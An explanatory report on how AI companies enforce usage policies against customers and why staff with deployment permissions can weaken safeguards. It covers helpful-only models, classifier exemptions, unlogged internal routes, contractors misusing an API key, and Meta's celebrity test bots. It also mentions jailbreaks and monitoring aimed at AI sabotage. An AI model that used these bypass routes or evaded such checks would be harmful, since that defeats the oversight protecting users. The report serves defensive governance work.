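# Staff with Deployment Permissions and the Enforcement of AI Usage Policies

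## How AI companies enforce usage policies, and what staff can change

A usage policy is a company's set of rules on what its AI models may be used for. Companies that sell access to models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), publish these rules and enforce them through model training, filtering software and human investigation. Most of what they publish about enforcement concerns customers. But their own employees and contractors build and run the enforcement systems, and some of them can change or bypass those systems.

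Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company terms. The policy lists users of Anthropic's apps, developers, businesses that reach Claude through cloud providers, and the end users of products built on Claude. It does not list employees, though an employee who types a prompt into Claude is plainly submitting an input. Some prohibitions apply to everyone, including those on weapons, malware and sexual material involving children. Other uses are allowed on conditions. For example, a company that uses Claude to produce medical advice for a patient must have a qualified person review the advice first. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover many of the same topics more briefly.

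Both companies also prohibit unapproved attempts to defeat their safeguards. Anthropic bans jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that the model gives an answer it would normally refuse, unless the company has authorised it beforehand. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing". The same prompt can therefore be a violation or part of a staff member's routine work, depending on whether someone with the authority to do so approved it.

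### One request from a customer

Suppose a customer uses the API, which lets outside software query the model, to ask Claude how to alter a virus so that existing treatments no longer work against it. Anthropic prohibits this outright.

The most familiar obstacle is the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the customer would usually be refused. But training alone is weak protection against a determined person. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that many widely known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models.

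The system prompt, a block of standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before it sees the user's message, adds a little enforcement. The operator can use it to keep the model on certain topics or have it turn others away. Anthropic and OpenAI write the system prompts for their own apps, but a customer who builds on the API writes their own, so that prompt can restrain the public who use the customer's chatbot but not the customer.

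A blocking classifier is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and stops prohibited content. Companies use these classifiers largely because a model's refusals can fail. If a customer's jailbreak gets Claude to start answering, the classifier can still cut the answer off. Anthropic runs classifiers for chemical and biological weapons content on its more capable models. In February it left them off weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which it judged to add little to the risk. It also pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the full range of blocked questions, and more than 100 of these researchers were active in an average month.

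A customer who keeps triggering the classifier might try to change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Enough bad examples can weaken the model's trained refusals. Anthropic filters the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, then runs automated tests to check whether the fine-tuned model has kept its refusals. A customer might instead package the request as a custom chatbot and share it. OpenAI lets users publish such chatbots, which it calls GPTs. According to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI can restrict access to a particular GPT or remove it from its store.

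OpenAI once required developers to register their applications and pass a review, according to the change log attached to its policies. In November 2022, it replaced registration with monitoring for violations. However, it requires prior approval in some cases, including national security and law enforcement uses, and services that give third parties direct access to its models.

AI companies also enforce their policies at the account level. OpenAI searches activity on its services with classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, and takes reports from users. It passes some flagged content to human reviewers, who can warn a customer or end their access. At Anthropic, this is the job of the Safeguards team, which combines specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Anthropic also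 publishes reports on particular abusers, and its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Customers filed 398,000 appeals in the same period and won 42,000. These totals show that Anthropic routinely cuts off customers' access, but they are poor evidence of how often anyone asks about viruses, because they include people banned for breaking other terms, such as the rule on which countries Anthropic serves.

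Customers can also ask to be exempted from some of these layers. As of February, Anthropic had exempted some users from its biological classifiers after vetting them by hand. One life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them. Anthropic used to exempt large organisations as a whole, but since November 2025 it has granted exemptions to named individuals within them who can show a need. A separate government product runs without the classifiers for users with US security clearances.

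### The same request from an employee

Now an employee of the company asks the same question about the virus. Researchers call this internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include both unreleased models and released models run inside the company with expanded access or reduced safety filters. How the request is handled depends on which model the employee queries and how they access it.

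Companies keep helpful-only models, which are trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. When Anthropic tested one based on Claude Opus 4.6, it almost never refused openly, and refusals stayed rare even when the system prompt told it to refuse. Removing trained refusals therefore also removes much of the protection that system prompt instructions provide.

An employee with direct access to a model can write their own system prompt or send none.

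Blocking classifiers may be absent if the employee's account or traffic route is exempt. Refusals are separate, because they come from the model itself. An employee could be using the ordinary public model, which still refuses as usual, on a route where no classifier checks the answer before it arrives.

The checks on fine-tunes and published bots may also be absent. They are part of the customer products, which a researcher who trains a model directly on the company's own computers doesn't need. Even in those products, Anthropic disables the checks in a very small number of cases, limited to "especially low risk use cases that involve company personnel". This seems to mean Anthropic's own personnel, in which case the involvement of staff is part of the reason for disabling the checks.

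Account monitoring is the hardest layer to judge. The company may not log internal traffic, or may log it but not read it. Even to someone reading the logs, a question about altering a virus looks the same as a colleague's test of the filters. Banning a customer account also does little to restrict someone whose access comes with their job.

The gaps described above are possible gaps, not confirmed ones. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found that the public knows little about how companies deploy models internally, including which safeguards those models carry. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic because it has published more than its competitors, which doesn't indicate that its practice is worse. Staff do work under some controls. Anthropic (2026), in a summary of its voluntary commitments, describes two-party controls on its models, with a check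 on each user's access and multifactor authentication. Controls like these govern who can reach a model, but not what that person then asks it or releases to the public.

### What staff can change

The employee in that example only asked a question. Staff with deployment permission also have the technical ability to change what a running model does, or to release a model or bot to users. Companies rarely publish who holds which permission, so the right-hand column below follows the usual division of labour in software companies and will be wrong in places for any particular company.

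| What staff can change | What the change does | Who usually holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Rewrites the standing instructions for every user of a product | Product and prompt engineers, and managers who can direct them |
| Configuration flags | Turns a feature or safeguard on or off without touching the model or its code | Infrastructure engineers and whoever is on call |
| Exempt accounts | Releases a person, an account or a route from a classifier or a review | Safeguards staff and account administrators |
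| Fine-tunes | Produces a new version of the model that may have lost some refusals | Researchers and engineers who adapt models for customers |
| Helpful-only models | Gives the user answers that the public model would refuse | Capability testers, red teams and the people who train classifiers |
| Published test bots | Puts an experimental bot or persona where the public can find it | Product and design staff, and contractors working for them |

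These powers differ most in how many people they affect. When an employee queries a helpful-only model, only that employee sees the answer. An edit to the system prompt of a consumer app changes the model's behaviour for everyone who opens the app, within minutes if the company has no staged release. A fine-tuned model on a researcher's machine doesn't affect the public until somebody connects it to a product.

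Configuration flags deserve extra scrutiny because they are easy to set and easy to forget. An engineer can set one in seconds, often without changing any code that a colleague would review, and it stays set until someone remembers to turn it off. A flag can also do more than its name suggests. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a flag for internal use that turned off logging as well as blocking. Without logging, the company has no record showing that the blocking was off.

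In a small team, the same engineer may also be able to combine these powers by training a fine-tune, exempting the account that runs it and publishing the bot built on it. Each step might look minor to a colleague who saw only that one.

### Why staff need reduced safeguards

Much safety work can't be done with the safeguards in place, so limiting every employee to the customer's version of the model would be simple but would make the models less safe.

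The clearest reason to remove a model's safeguards is to measure its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had the internet, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average against 25% for the control group, about 2.5 times as high and just under the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger protections. The ratio was 1.7 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Every participant in the Opus 4 group still made critical errors. Results of this kind fed into Anthropic's decision to put the stronger protections on Opus 4 and leave them off Sonnet 4. If the model had refused to help, the company would have learned little about what someone who stole the model, or a skilled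 jailbreaker, could get out of it.

Filters also need testing. Checking whether a classifier catches dangerous answers requires examples of them, which a model that refuses won't supply. Anthropic uses helpful-only models to generate training data for its classifiers and to simulate knowledgeable users in automated tests of other models. It also lists more everyday misuse, including fraud and incitement to violence, among the subjects of its internal and external red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

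Outside testers also need reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cybersecurity evaluators, and some early partners doing defensive work, get models with weaker filters so they can measure capability accurately. Anthropic had already noted in October 2024 that safety testing might require tailored safeguards, according to the published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026).

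These are good reasons, and fairly narrow ones. Anthropic does not generally use its helpful-only models for coding or ordinary advice. None of the purposes above requires the model to be open to the whole staff, or the exemption to outlast the test, or the public to be anywhere near it. (How a company might divide access to helpful-only models into tiers is a question for later.)

### Who counts as an insider

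An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems, including employees, contractors and executives, whether or not they mean harm. Delaney and colleagues describe insider threats more narrowly, as employees or contractors with privileged access who may misuse, steal or maliciously modify internal models. That suits their subject, the catastrophic risks of internal use, which laws in California and New York now oblige developers to address. The wider definition works better for a usage policy, because the same requests get through whether an engineer forgets to turn a filter back on or a saboteur turns it off.

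Intent still matters for choosing a remedy. A malicious insider wants the prohibited result, or wants to sell it, and will work around controls and hide the traces. Companies concede that this person is hard to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard it then applied to its more capable models, and in February 2026 it still excluded them when it described how hard its models would be to steal. Theft is also the harder route, since someone who already has permission to edit a system prompt can misuse a model without stealing it.

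A careless insider bypasses a safeguard by accident, by picking the wrong model from a menu or leaving a test setting in place. Better defaults help a lot to prevent these mistakes. In August 2026, Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, with weaker protections than it intended.

Defaults and warnings do much less to stop a well-meaning insider who knowingly removes a safeguard and thinks doing so is right. For example, a support engineer might find that a classifier keeps blocking a hospital's legitimate questions about infection. The engineer exempts the hospital's entire account, intending to narrow the exemption later. A warning wouldn't change the engineer's mind, because the engineer has already weighed the risk and has a patient's doctor on the phone. The missing safeguard is review by a second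 person who is under less pressure to approve the exemption.

A senior person acting within their formal authority is harder still to guard against. An executive who tells an engineer to change the system prompt may not be breaking any rule, since the company has authorized that executive to decide what the product does. The engineer has a superior's instruction, and the log shows an approved change. Background checks and misuse alerts are designed to catch people who exceed their authority, so they don't apply to this executive.

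## Why changes made by staff escape the review that customers face

Five ordinary habits seem to explain why AI companies review their staff less closely than their customers. Companies rarely intend this difference, and each habit looks reasonable to the people who have it. One small change can illustrate most of them. Suppose users complain that a company's chatbot sends them to a doctor over every headache, and a product engineer adds a sentence to the system prompt telling it to answer medical questions directly. A customer selling a chatbot that gives patients medical advice would have to meet the conditions in the usage policy, but the engineer may not deal with anyone who knows those conditions exist.

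### Safeguards belong to a route

Apart from trained refusals, most safeguards are attached to a product or an account, not the model. When an engineer builds another route to the same model, such as a test page or a site where contractors rate answers, that route lacks these safeguards unless somebody connects them. Anthropic's feedback platforms for contractors, which the next section covers, had such a gap.

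The gap is easy to miss because the model still refuses obviously harmful questions on the new route. An engineer who tries a few of them may conclude that the protections are working.

Access can also outlast the reason for granting it. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, used 30 cases to map how sabotage by insiders develops, with particular attention to access paths, the ways of reaching a critical system. In one of their examples, a manager gives a software developer the system administrator's password during a busy period. Nobody keeps a list of who has it, and the manager later forgets or resigns. The developer can still get in, but the organisation no longer knows that. A classifier exemption can also remain in place unnoticed if the person who granted it never wrote it down.

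### Colleagues trust the author

Companies review customers' work partly because they don't know the customers, whereas they hired the engineer and have seen good work from them so far. A colleague approving the headache sentence may therefore look at the engineer's name and skim the rest. This is usually a sensible way to save attention, but good character is poor evidence that the engineer has read the rule on medical advice or thought about what the chatbot will now tell someone with chest pain. The test bots that a Meta employee published may be an example of this kind of trust.

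Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, drew ten lessons for nuclear facilities from security failures in many fields, including intelligence, banking and the protection of political leaders. They warn about the halo effect, in which managers assume that an employee they like is trustworthy. They also argue that organisations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite tend to believe insider problems happen elsewhere. AI laboratories hire selectively and talk a lot about their mission, so they are probably prone to the same belief.

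Moore and his co-authors describe a "trust trap" in which managers who trust their staff let monitoring lapse, find fewer warning signs as a result, and so trust their staff more. In their account, this continues until a compromise is too big to miss.

### A prompt looks lighter than code

Many software teams have a second engineer review a code change before its release. The headache sentence is in plain English, took a minute to write, and won't crash anything, so it doesn't look like a code change that needs review. A configuration flag looks even more minor. If the company keeps its prompts and flags in a separate settings tool, the change may never enter the code review queue.

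Even a short change can have a large effect, though, because a system prompt reaches every user. In 2025, staff edits to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok caused public incidents. A prompt can also be harder to judge by reading than code, because its wording may affect answers to questions that nobody thought to try.

Conventional software has an older version of this problem. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) that some organisations review code strictly while they build a system, then relax the controls once it is live and stable. A chatbot's prompt and flags mostly change after launch, when the controls in such organisations are looser.

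One of their cases shows how long a trusted person's change can go unread. A computer specialist at an investment bank wrote a program that helped bond traders judge risk, and later became a trader there. Angry with management, she altered the program to make the traders' deals riskier in steps too small to notice. She wanted the bank and its customers to lose $1 million over a year. The bank discovered the tampering more by luck than by any procedure, when another programmer tried to modify the code, and this limited the damage to $50,000 in repairs.

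### Policy teams police customers

The people who know the usage policy best usually work on a team that reviews customer accounts. Their power to warn or ban customers doesn't extend to the product engineer. They may not hear about the new sentence until it is live, and if they object, the decision probably belongs to a product manager whose job is to reduce complaints. This is an inference from how the companies describe these teams. The powers they publish concern users, but a company could also give its policy staff an unpublished veto over internal changes.

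Seniority makes the problem worse. Bunn and Sagan's examples of insiders who meant no harm include John Deutch, who used an unsecured, internet-connected computer for very sensitive secrets while he was director of the CIA. A security officer who wanted to stop him would have had to confront the head of the agency.

People may also fail to use their authority when the target is a colleague. Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, spent years telling peers and supervisors that he thought suicide bombing was justified. According to Bunn and Sagan, no officer at his hospital began proceedings to remove him, partly because the process was slow and burdensome and partly because he was about to transfer to another base. His written evaluations stayed positive. In 2009 he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. Such attacks are rare, but people are commonly reluctant to start a tedious process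 against a colleague.

### Speed rewards skipping a step

If the engineer releases the headache sentence today, the complaints stop today. A review would delay that, and everyone on the team would notice. The benefit would be that some user never received a bad answer, and preventing that wouldn't earn anyone a promotion. Gardner and colleagues put slower turnaround first among the difficulties of change control. Bunn and Sagan observe that managers are often tempted to have staff bend security rules to meet a deadline.

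Rewards can also undermine a review that does take place. At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, the security contractor's pay depended partly on how well its guards repelled mock attacks. The guards were rated "outstanding" and the contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Government inspectors later found that its managers had been telling the guards which buildings the attackers would target, up to three weeks ahead. An AI company that judged its product teams by how quickly they passed policy review would risk similar cheating.

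More review is not always better. Bunn and Sagan quote one security specialist's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. The figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement, but people who meet many senseless rules do stop taking the sensible ones seriously. Engineers who needed a committee's approval to fix a comma in a prompt would soon find ways to avoid asking for it.

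### Is staff abuse rare enough to justify lighter review?

A decent argument for reviewing staff less is that an employee's change is less likely to break the policy than a customer's bot. Employees have passed interviews and perhaps background checks. They also work under their own names and can lose their jobs, whereas a banned customer can often open a new account.

This is probably true. Bunn and Sagan, who write about the danger from insiders, accept that serious cases are relatively rare. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2017 American survey in which insiders were the known or suspected cause of 20% of electronic crime events.

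The expected harm of a change depends on both the chance that it breaks the policy and the number of people it would affect. Suppose a customer's bot has 1,000 users and a 1% chance of breaking the policy in a way that affects all of them. Across many such bots, an average of 10 people per bot would be affected. Now suppose a staff change to a popular app reaches 10 million users and has a 0.01% chance of doing the same. The average is then 1,000 people per change. The staff change is 100 times less likely to break the policy, but its expected harm is 100 times greater because it reaches 10,000 times as many users. The expected harms would be equal if the staff change had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the policy.

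The calculation is crude because it assumes that a violation hurts each user equally, and it compares one bot with one change when a company has many of both. If a company hosts 100,000 such bots and its staff make 100 such changes a year, the bots would affect an expected million people and the staff changes 100,000. Customers could therefore still cause most of the harm, so the calculation is no reason to stop reviewing them. It is more useful for deciding where to assign the next reviewer. Checking one staff change covers as much expected harm as checking 100 bots, and a company can realistically read 100 changes with care.

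The reach of an action also can't justify reviewing everything that staff do. A company that wants to control what employees ask a helpful-only model has to justify this by how much damage one person could do with the answer.

The argument from rarity also leaves out careless and well-meant changes, which affect users just as much as abuse does. And a company that barely looks at its staff's changes doesn't know how many of them break the policy. With the numbers above, 9,999 of every 10,000 staff changes would cause no trouble, so a company could skip review for years and think experience had proved it right.

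### What studies of insiders found

CERT's research on sabotage began in a joint project with the US Secret Service. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covers 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which someone set out to damage an American organisation in a critical sector, or a person connected with it. Most of these organisations were in information and telecommunications. The researchers read investigators' files and court records, interviewed some of the people involved, and traced each incident back from the damage to the first sign that the person was considering it.

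Some 86% of the saboteurs had technical jobs, and 90% had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. A specific event, often a dismissal or a dispute with the employer, set off 92% of the incidents, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. In 61% of cases the insider relied on access more than skill, using nothing more advanced than ordinary commands or gaps in physical security.

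Moore and colleagues re-examined the 30 cases with the fullest files. In 93% of them, the insider had exploited weak access controls, a category that includes being able to release code into a live system without anyone checking it. In 87%, the insider had taken technical steps beforehand that the organisation failed to detect, such as setting up a hidden account. The access-control finding is the closest parallel in the CERT research to the gap in AI companies, where an engineer may be able to publish a new prompt without anyone checking it.

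The rest applies less well, because these studies start from incidents that somebody detected, and largely from ones that reached the authorities. Prosecutors charged 90% of the insiders in the 2005 study. CERT's collection has since grown to more than 3,000 incidents, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. An engineer who weakens a safeguard to help a customer will almost never end up in court, so such insiders hardly appear in the data. Keeney and colleagues warn that their cases may not be representative, and Moore and colleagues say theirs don't support confident generalisation.

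In the 2005 study, 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation, and only 43% had authorised access when they struck. Closing accounts promptly could have stopped many of them, but it would not stop a current employee who uses a permission as the company granted it.

Detection may also be harder. Most of the organisations in the study discovered the attack because a system failed or behaved oddly. A chatbot that starts giving reckless medical advice keeps running normally, and some users may prefer it.

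The studies also can't show how common insider incidents are, because they don't include a count of the employees who had the same access and did no harm. For the same reason, their behavioural warning signs are weak predictors. Moore and colleagues report that 97% of the insiders they studied had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand, but the worrying behaviour included lateness and poor job performance, and many employees who do no harm are also late.

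Bunn and Sagan come closer to the ordinary case, because one of their ten lessons is that insiders can do serious damage without malice. They criticise the International Atomic Energy Agency for including malice in its definition of an insider. American government definitions generally don't, as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. In one of Bunn and Sagan's examples, a Russian nuclear institute had two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, in the hallway leading to its vault. On Thursdays the building next door processed medical isotopes, which set off the more sensitive American detector, so the staff switched it off on those days. They meant no harm, but everyone inside knew that a theft was less likely to be detected on a Thursday.

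An engineer who turns off a classifier because it keeps blocking legitimate work is doing much the same thing. But Bunn and Sagan chose their cases to illustrate mistakes, so the cases show how such mistakes happen but not how often.

### Laboratory security has concentrated on theft

AI companies worry about insiders mainly as people who might steal something. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a detailed framework for preventing the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats. The study covers 38 methods of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to nation states, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and proposes benchmark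 protections for each. A company at a higher level could expect to withstand more capable attackers.

RAND had good reasons to focus on weights. By then, training a leading model could cost nearly $200 million, and a thief who steals the weights gets the model without paying for the training and can run it without restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because the files are enormous and most staff can do their work without being able to copy them. Finally, a company can't take back a stolen model, whereas it can reverse a bad prompt within minutes of noticing it.

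But RAND explicitly excluded other problems from the study, including misuse of a model through legitimate access and protection of the model's integrity. A company could make its weights almost impossible to steal and still let one person rewrite the instructions that millions of users depend on.

Some of the same measures could serve both purposes. In a newsletter about the study, RAND advised AI companies to cut the number of people with access to weights and to set up insider threat programmes. Such a programme could also cover prompts and exemptions, but only if the company chose to extend it.

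More recent work still focuses mostly on theft and catastrophe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the research ideas behind a model, which an employee could give away in a short conversation. It introduces controls on insider risk at the third of its five levels, but these are meant to stop leaks. Delaney and colleagues go beyond theft, but the main harms they list are sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and stolen weights, so a report that followed their list would leave out a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

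Anthropic's documents follow a similar pattern. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders mentioned earlier concerns theft of the model under ASL-3, the company's name for its stronger set of protections. It doesn't address how well the company could stop an employee from misusing a model that stays inside the company.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes monitoring inside the company, including automated checks on proposed code changes and on how staff use Claude Code, its programming tool. It presents these as safeguards against sabotage by the AI. Someone looking for misuse by staff might also find it in the records. The company planned to issue a new risk report every three to six months, so anyone assessing the company should check whether the latest one still leaves out sophisticated insiders.

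## Finding internal and test exemptions that reach the public

An exemption meant for a handful of staff can end up covering thousands of people. It can also remain in place after whoever granted it has forgotten it, so a company can't find its old exemptions just by asking around. It needs an inventory of every way to access its models.

### Listing the routes

A route is a path a request takes from a person or program to a model, such as the public app or the customer API. Most AI companies probably also have a site where contractors rate answers, a connection for outside evaluators, and test pages that engineers built and never took down.

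An engineer first lists every account, key and internal service that sent a request in the past three months to the machines that run the models, then groups those with the same kind of users and the same settings. Asking each team to name its routes is quicker but finds only the ones people remember. If some traffic has no known owner, finding one takes priority over everything else on the list.

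The company then records who uses each route, which safeguards run, who can switch them off, whether the company logs the route's use, and when any exemption ends. The entry on users should include how many there are and who vetted them. The entry on logging should separate transcripts, which record what people and the model wrote, from flags, which record that a classifier was triggered, because a company can keep one without the other.

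Here is part of an inventory for an invented company.

| Route | Who uses it | Safeguards that run | Who can switch them off | What the company logs | Exemption ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | 10 million members of the public | Refusals, system prompt, classifiers | Four on-call engineers | Transcripts and flags | No exemption |
| Contractor rating site | 8,000 contractors, vetted by two vendors | Refusals only | Any engineer on the data team | Transcripts | No date |
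| Bot test page | 30 designers, and anyone with the link | Refusals, the bot's system prompt | Whoever made the bot | Nothing | No date |
| Helpful-only model | 12 named testers | None | Head of testing | Transcripts and flags | 31 March |

The helpful-only model has the fewest safeguards, but it is the least worrying of the three exemptions. The company can name all twelve of its users and keeps full records, and their access ends in March. The rating site gives 8,000 unvetted people access to a model without classifiers, and nobody has set an end date. The test page is open to "anyone with the link", which means the public, so it is worse than it looks.

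An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone builds a new route. The simplest remedy is to have the model servers reject requests from any route that isn't listed.

### Anthropic's feedback platforms

Anthropic had a route much like the rating site. On its human feedback platforms, contractors talk with Claude and rate the answers, and companies use such ratings in training. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block biological weapons content. According to The Next Web, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in its 14 August 2026 risk report.

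The cause was the internal-use flag, which turned off logging as well as blocking. The contractors' traffic carried this flag, so there was no record of what the classifiers would have caught. The transcripts survived, but nothing prompted anyone to read them. The gap had existed for as long as the classifiers had, so an alarm triggered by a change in protection would not have gone off.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic conceded that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", which seems to mean the less capable of the attackers it plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. The company wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired at a vendor, and that a job in red-teaming would have been enough.

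After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon.

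This is decent evidence that ordinary contractors weren't openly asking for help with weapons. The search covered the whole period, and people read every flagged transcript that had no obvious innocent explanation.

The review is much weaker evidence about anyone with a cover story. Anthropic thought a red-teaming job was a route an attacker could have taken, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of missing all of them. The Next Web also doesn't report that anyone read the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Nearly all of those were probably routine safety work, but a review that clears transcripts because employees wrote them can't detect misuse by employees.

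Sonnet 5 checked what people asked, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. Any such search also misses some harmful messages. A company can estimate the share it misses by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, explains the company's reasoning that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But one person can have many short conversations. Anthropic itself argues for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days because requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to a weapons project. The company would therefore learn more from grouping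 the transcripts by contractor than from the length of each one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) also doubts that help has to be prolonged, since someone stuck on one step may need only one answer.

The discovery changed an earlier verdict. In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models in this area as very low. It now rates the February risk as low, and admits that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". (The August report also raised a separate rating, for misaligned AI, from very low to low. That is the change covered in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, and it had nothing to do with the contractors.)

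The omission matters more than the new word. Anthropic had assessed the routes it thought of, but it hadn't thought of the feedback platforms. The company now thinks it more likely that it has other such gaps it doesn't know about. Thezvi is struck by how long such mistakes last and how many people they reach. In another long-lasting mistake, described in the August report, filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Claude's training data had the wrong settings for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

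Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an external review of these reports since April 2026, but had not done so when the August report came out. The evaluation group METR published a review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers misalignment but not the biological section.

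### The API key

The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a second problem with the same platforms. Several people working for data-labelling vendors had used a flaw in the system to get an API key, the credential that lets software query a model, and had used it to reach models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without its biological classifiers.

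Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Thezvi agrees that a weapons plot is unlikely and would worry more that someone had copied the model's outputs to train a rival model.

The 90-minute response was good, but for weeks before it, the company depended on someone outside deciding to report the flaw. An inventory would have shown that a model as capable as Mythos Preview was available without classifiers through an environment that served contractors. It wouldn't necessarily have revealed the flaw, but a company can fix that kind of exposure without knowing how anyone might break in.

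### Meta's test bots

Any exemption at Meta consisted of calling something a test. In 2025 a product leader in the company's generative AI division made chatbots that impersonated the singer Taylor Swift and the racing driver Lewis Hamilton, according to Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Her other bots included a dominatrix, a "Brother's Hot Best Friend", and a "Roman Empire Simulator" that offered to cast the user as an 18-year-old peasant girl sold into sex slavery. The Swift bots flirted heavily with a Reuters tester and invited him to the singer's home in Nashville and her tour bus.

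Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, described the employee's bots as part of product testing. The bots displayed how often people had used them, and the total was more than 10 million interactions. One user can account for hundreds of interactions, but the total is still far more than a test by colleagues would produce. Meta removed the bots shortly after Reuters began trying them. The employee declined to comment.

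Meta's rules prohibit "direct impersonation". Stone said celebrity characters were acceptable as long as the company had labelled them as parodies. Both of the employee's Swift bots carried that label, though Reuters found other celebrity bots on Meta's platforms that didn't. Shortly before the story appeared, Meta deleted about a dozen bots, some with the label and some without, and Stone wouldn't comment on why. California law bars the commercial use of a person's name or likeness, with an exception for work that is entirely new. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, questioned whether the bots would qualify for that exception, because he thought they simply used the stars' images.

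A parody label addresses only the objection that users might think they are talking to Taylor Swift. It leaves open whether a company should offer them a sexual conversation with a likeness of her, and whether ten million interactions can count as a test.

The case shows that a member of staff could put sexual and celebrity bots in front of a mass audience, and that Meta afterwards explained them as testing. It doesn't establish that staff were exempt from any check. Ordinary users had made many of the celebrity bots on the platforms with Meta's public tool, and Reuters doesn't report whether the employee used the same tool or skipped any check that users faced. Meta's enforcement may simply have been weak for everybody. Stone blamed enforcement failures for a separate problem, the sexualised images that some celebrity bots produced.

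### Review should follow the audience

Three rules follow from these cases. One is that the level of review should depend on who can reach a model or bot, not on who made it. Anything that people outside a named test group can open should get the same review as a customer's product, even if an employee built it in an afternoon.

A larger audience increases the risk in two ways. Meta's bots could harm the people who used them, so more users meant more harm. On Anthropic's platforms the danger came from the users, and a larger group is more likely to include someone dangerous. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use an unfiltered model to work on a weapon. A team of 50 would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of including such a person, while a pool of 50,000 would have a chance of about 39%. The 1 in 100,000 rate is made up, but at any plausible rate, an exemption suitable for a small team can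 be reckless for a workforce of tens of thousands.

A company can enforce the rule partly through software, for example by restricting a test bot to approved accounts. Failing that, it could set an alert for when use exceeds what a test would need. Meta's bots displayed running totals of their interactions, so an alert at 1,000 would have gone off after about 0.01% of the eventual traffic.

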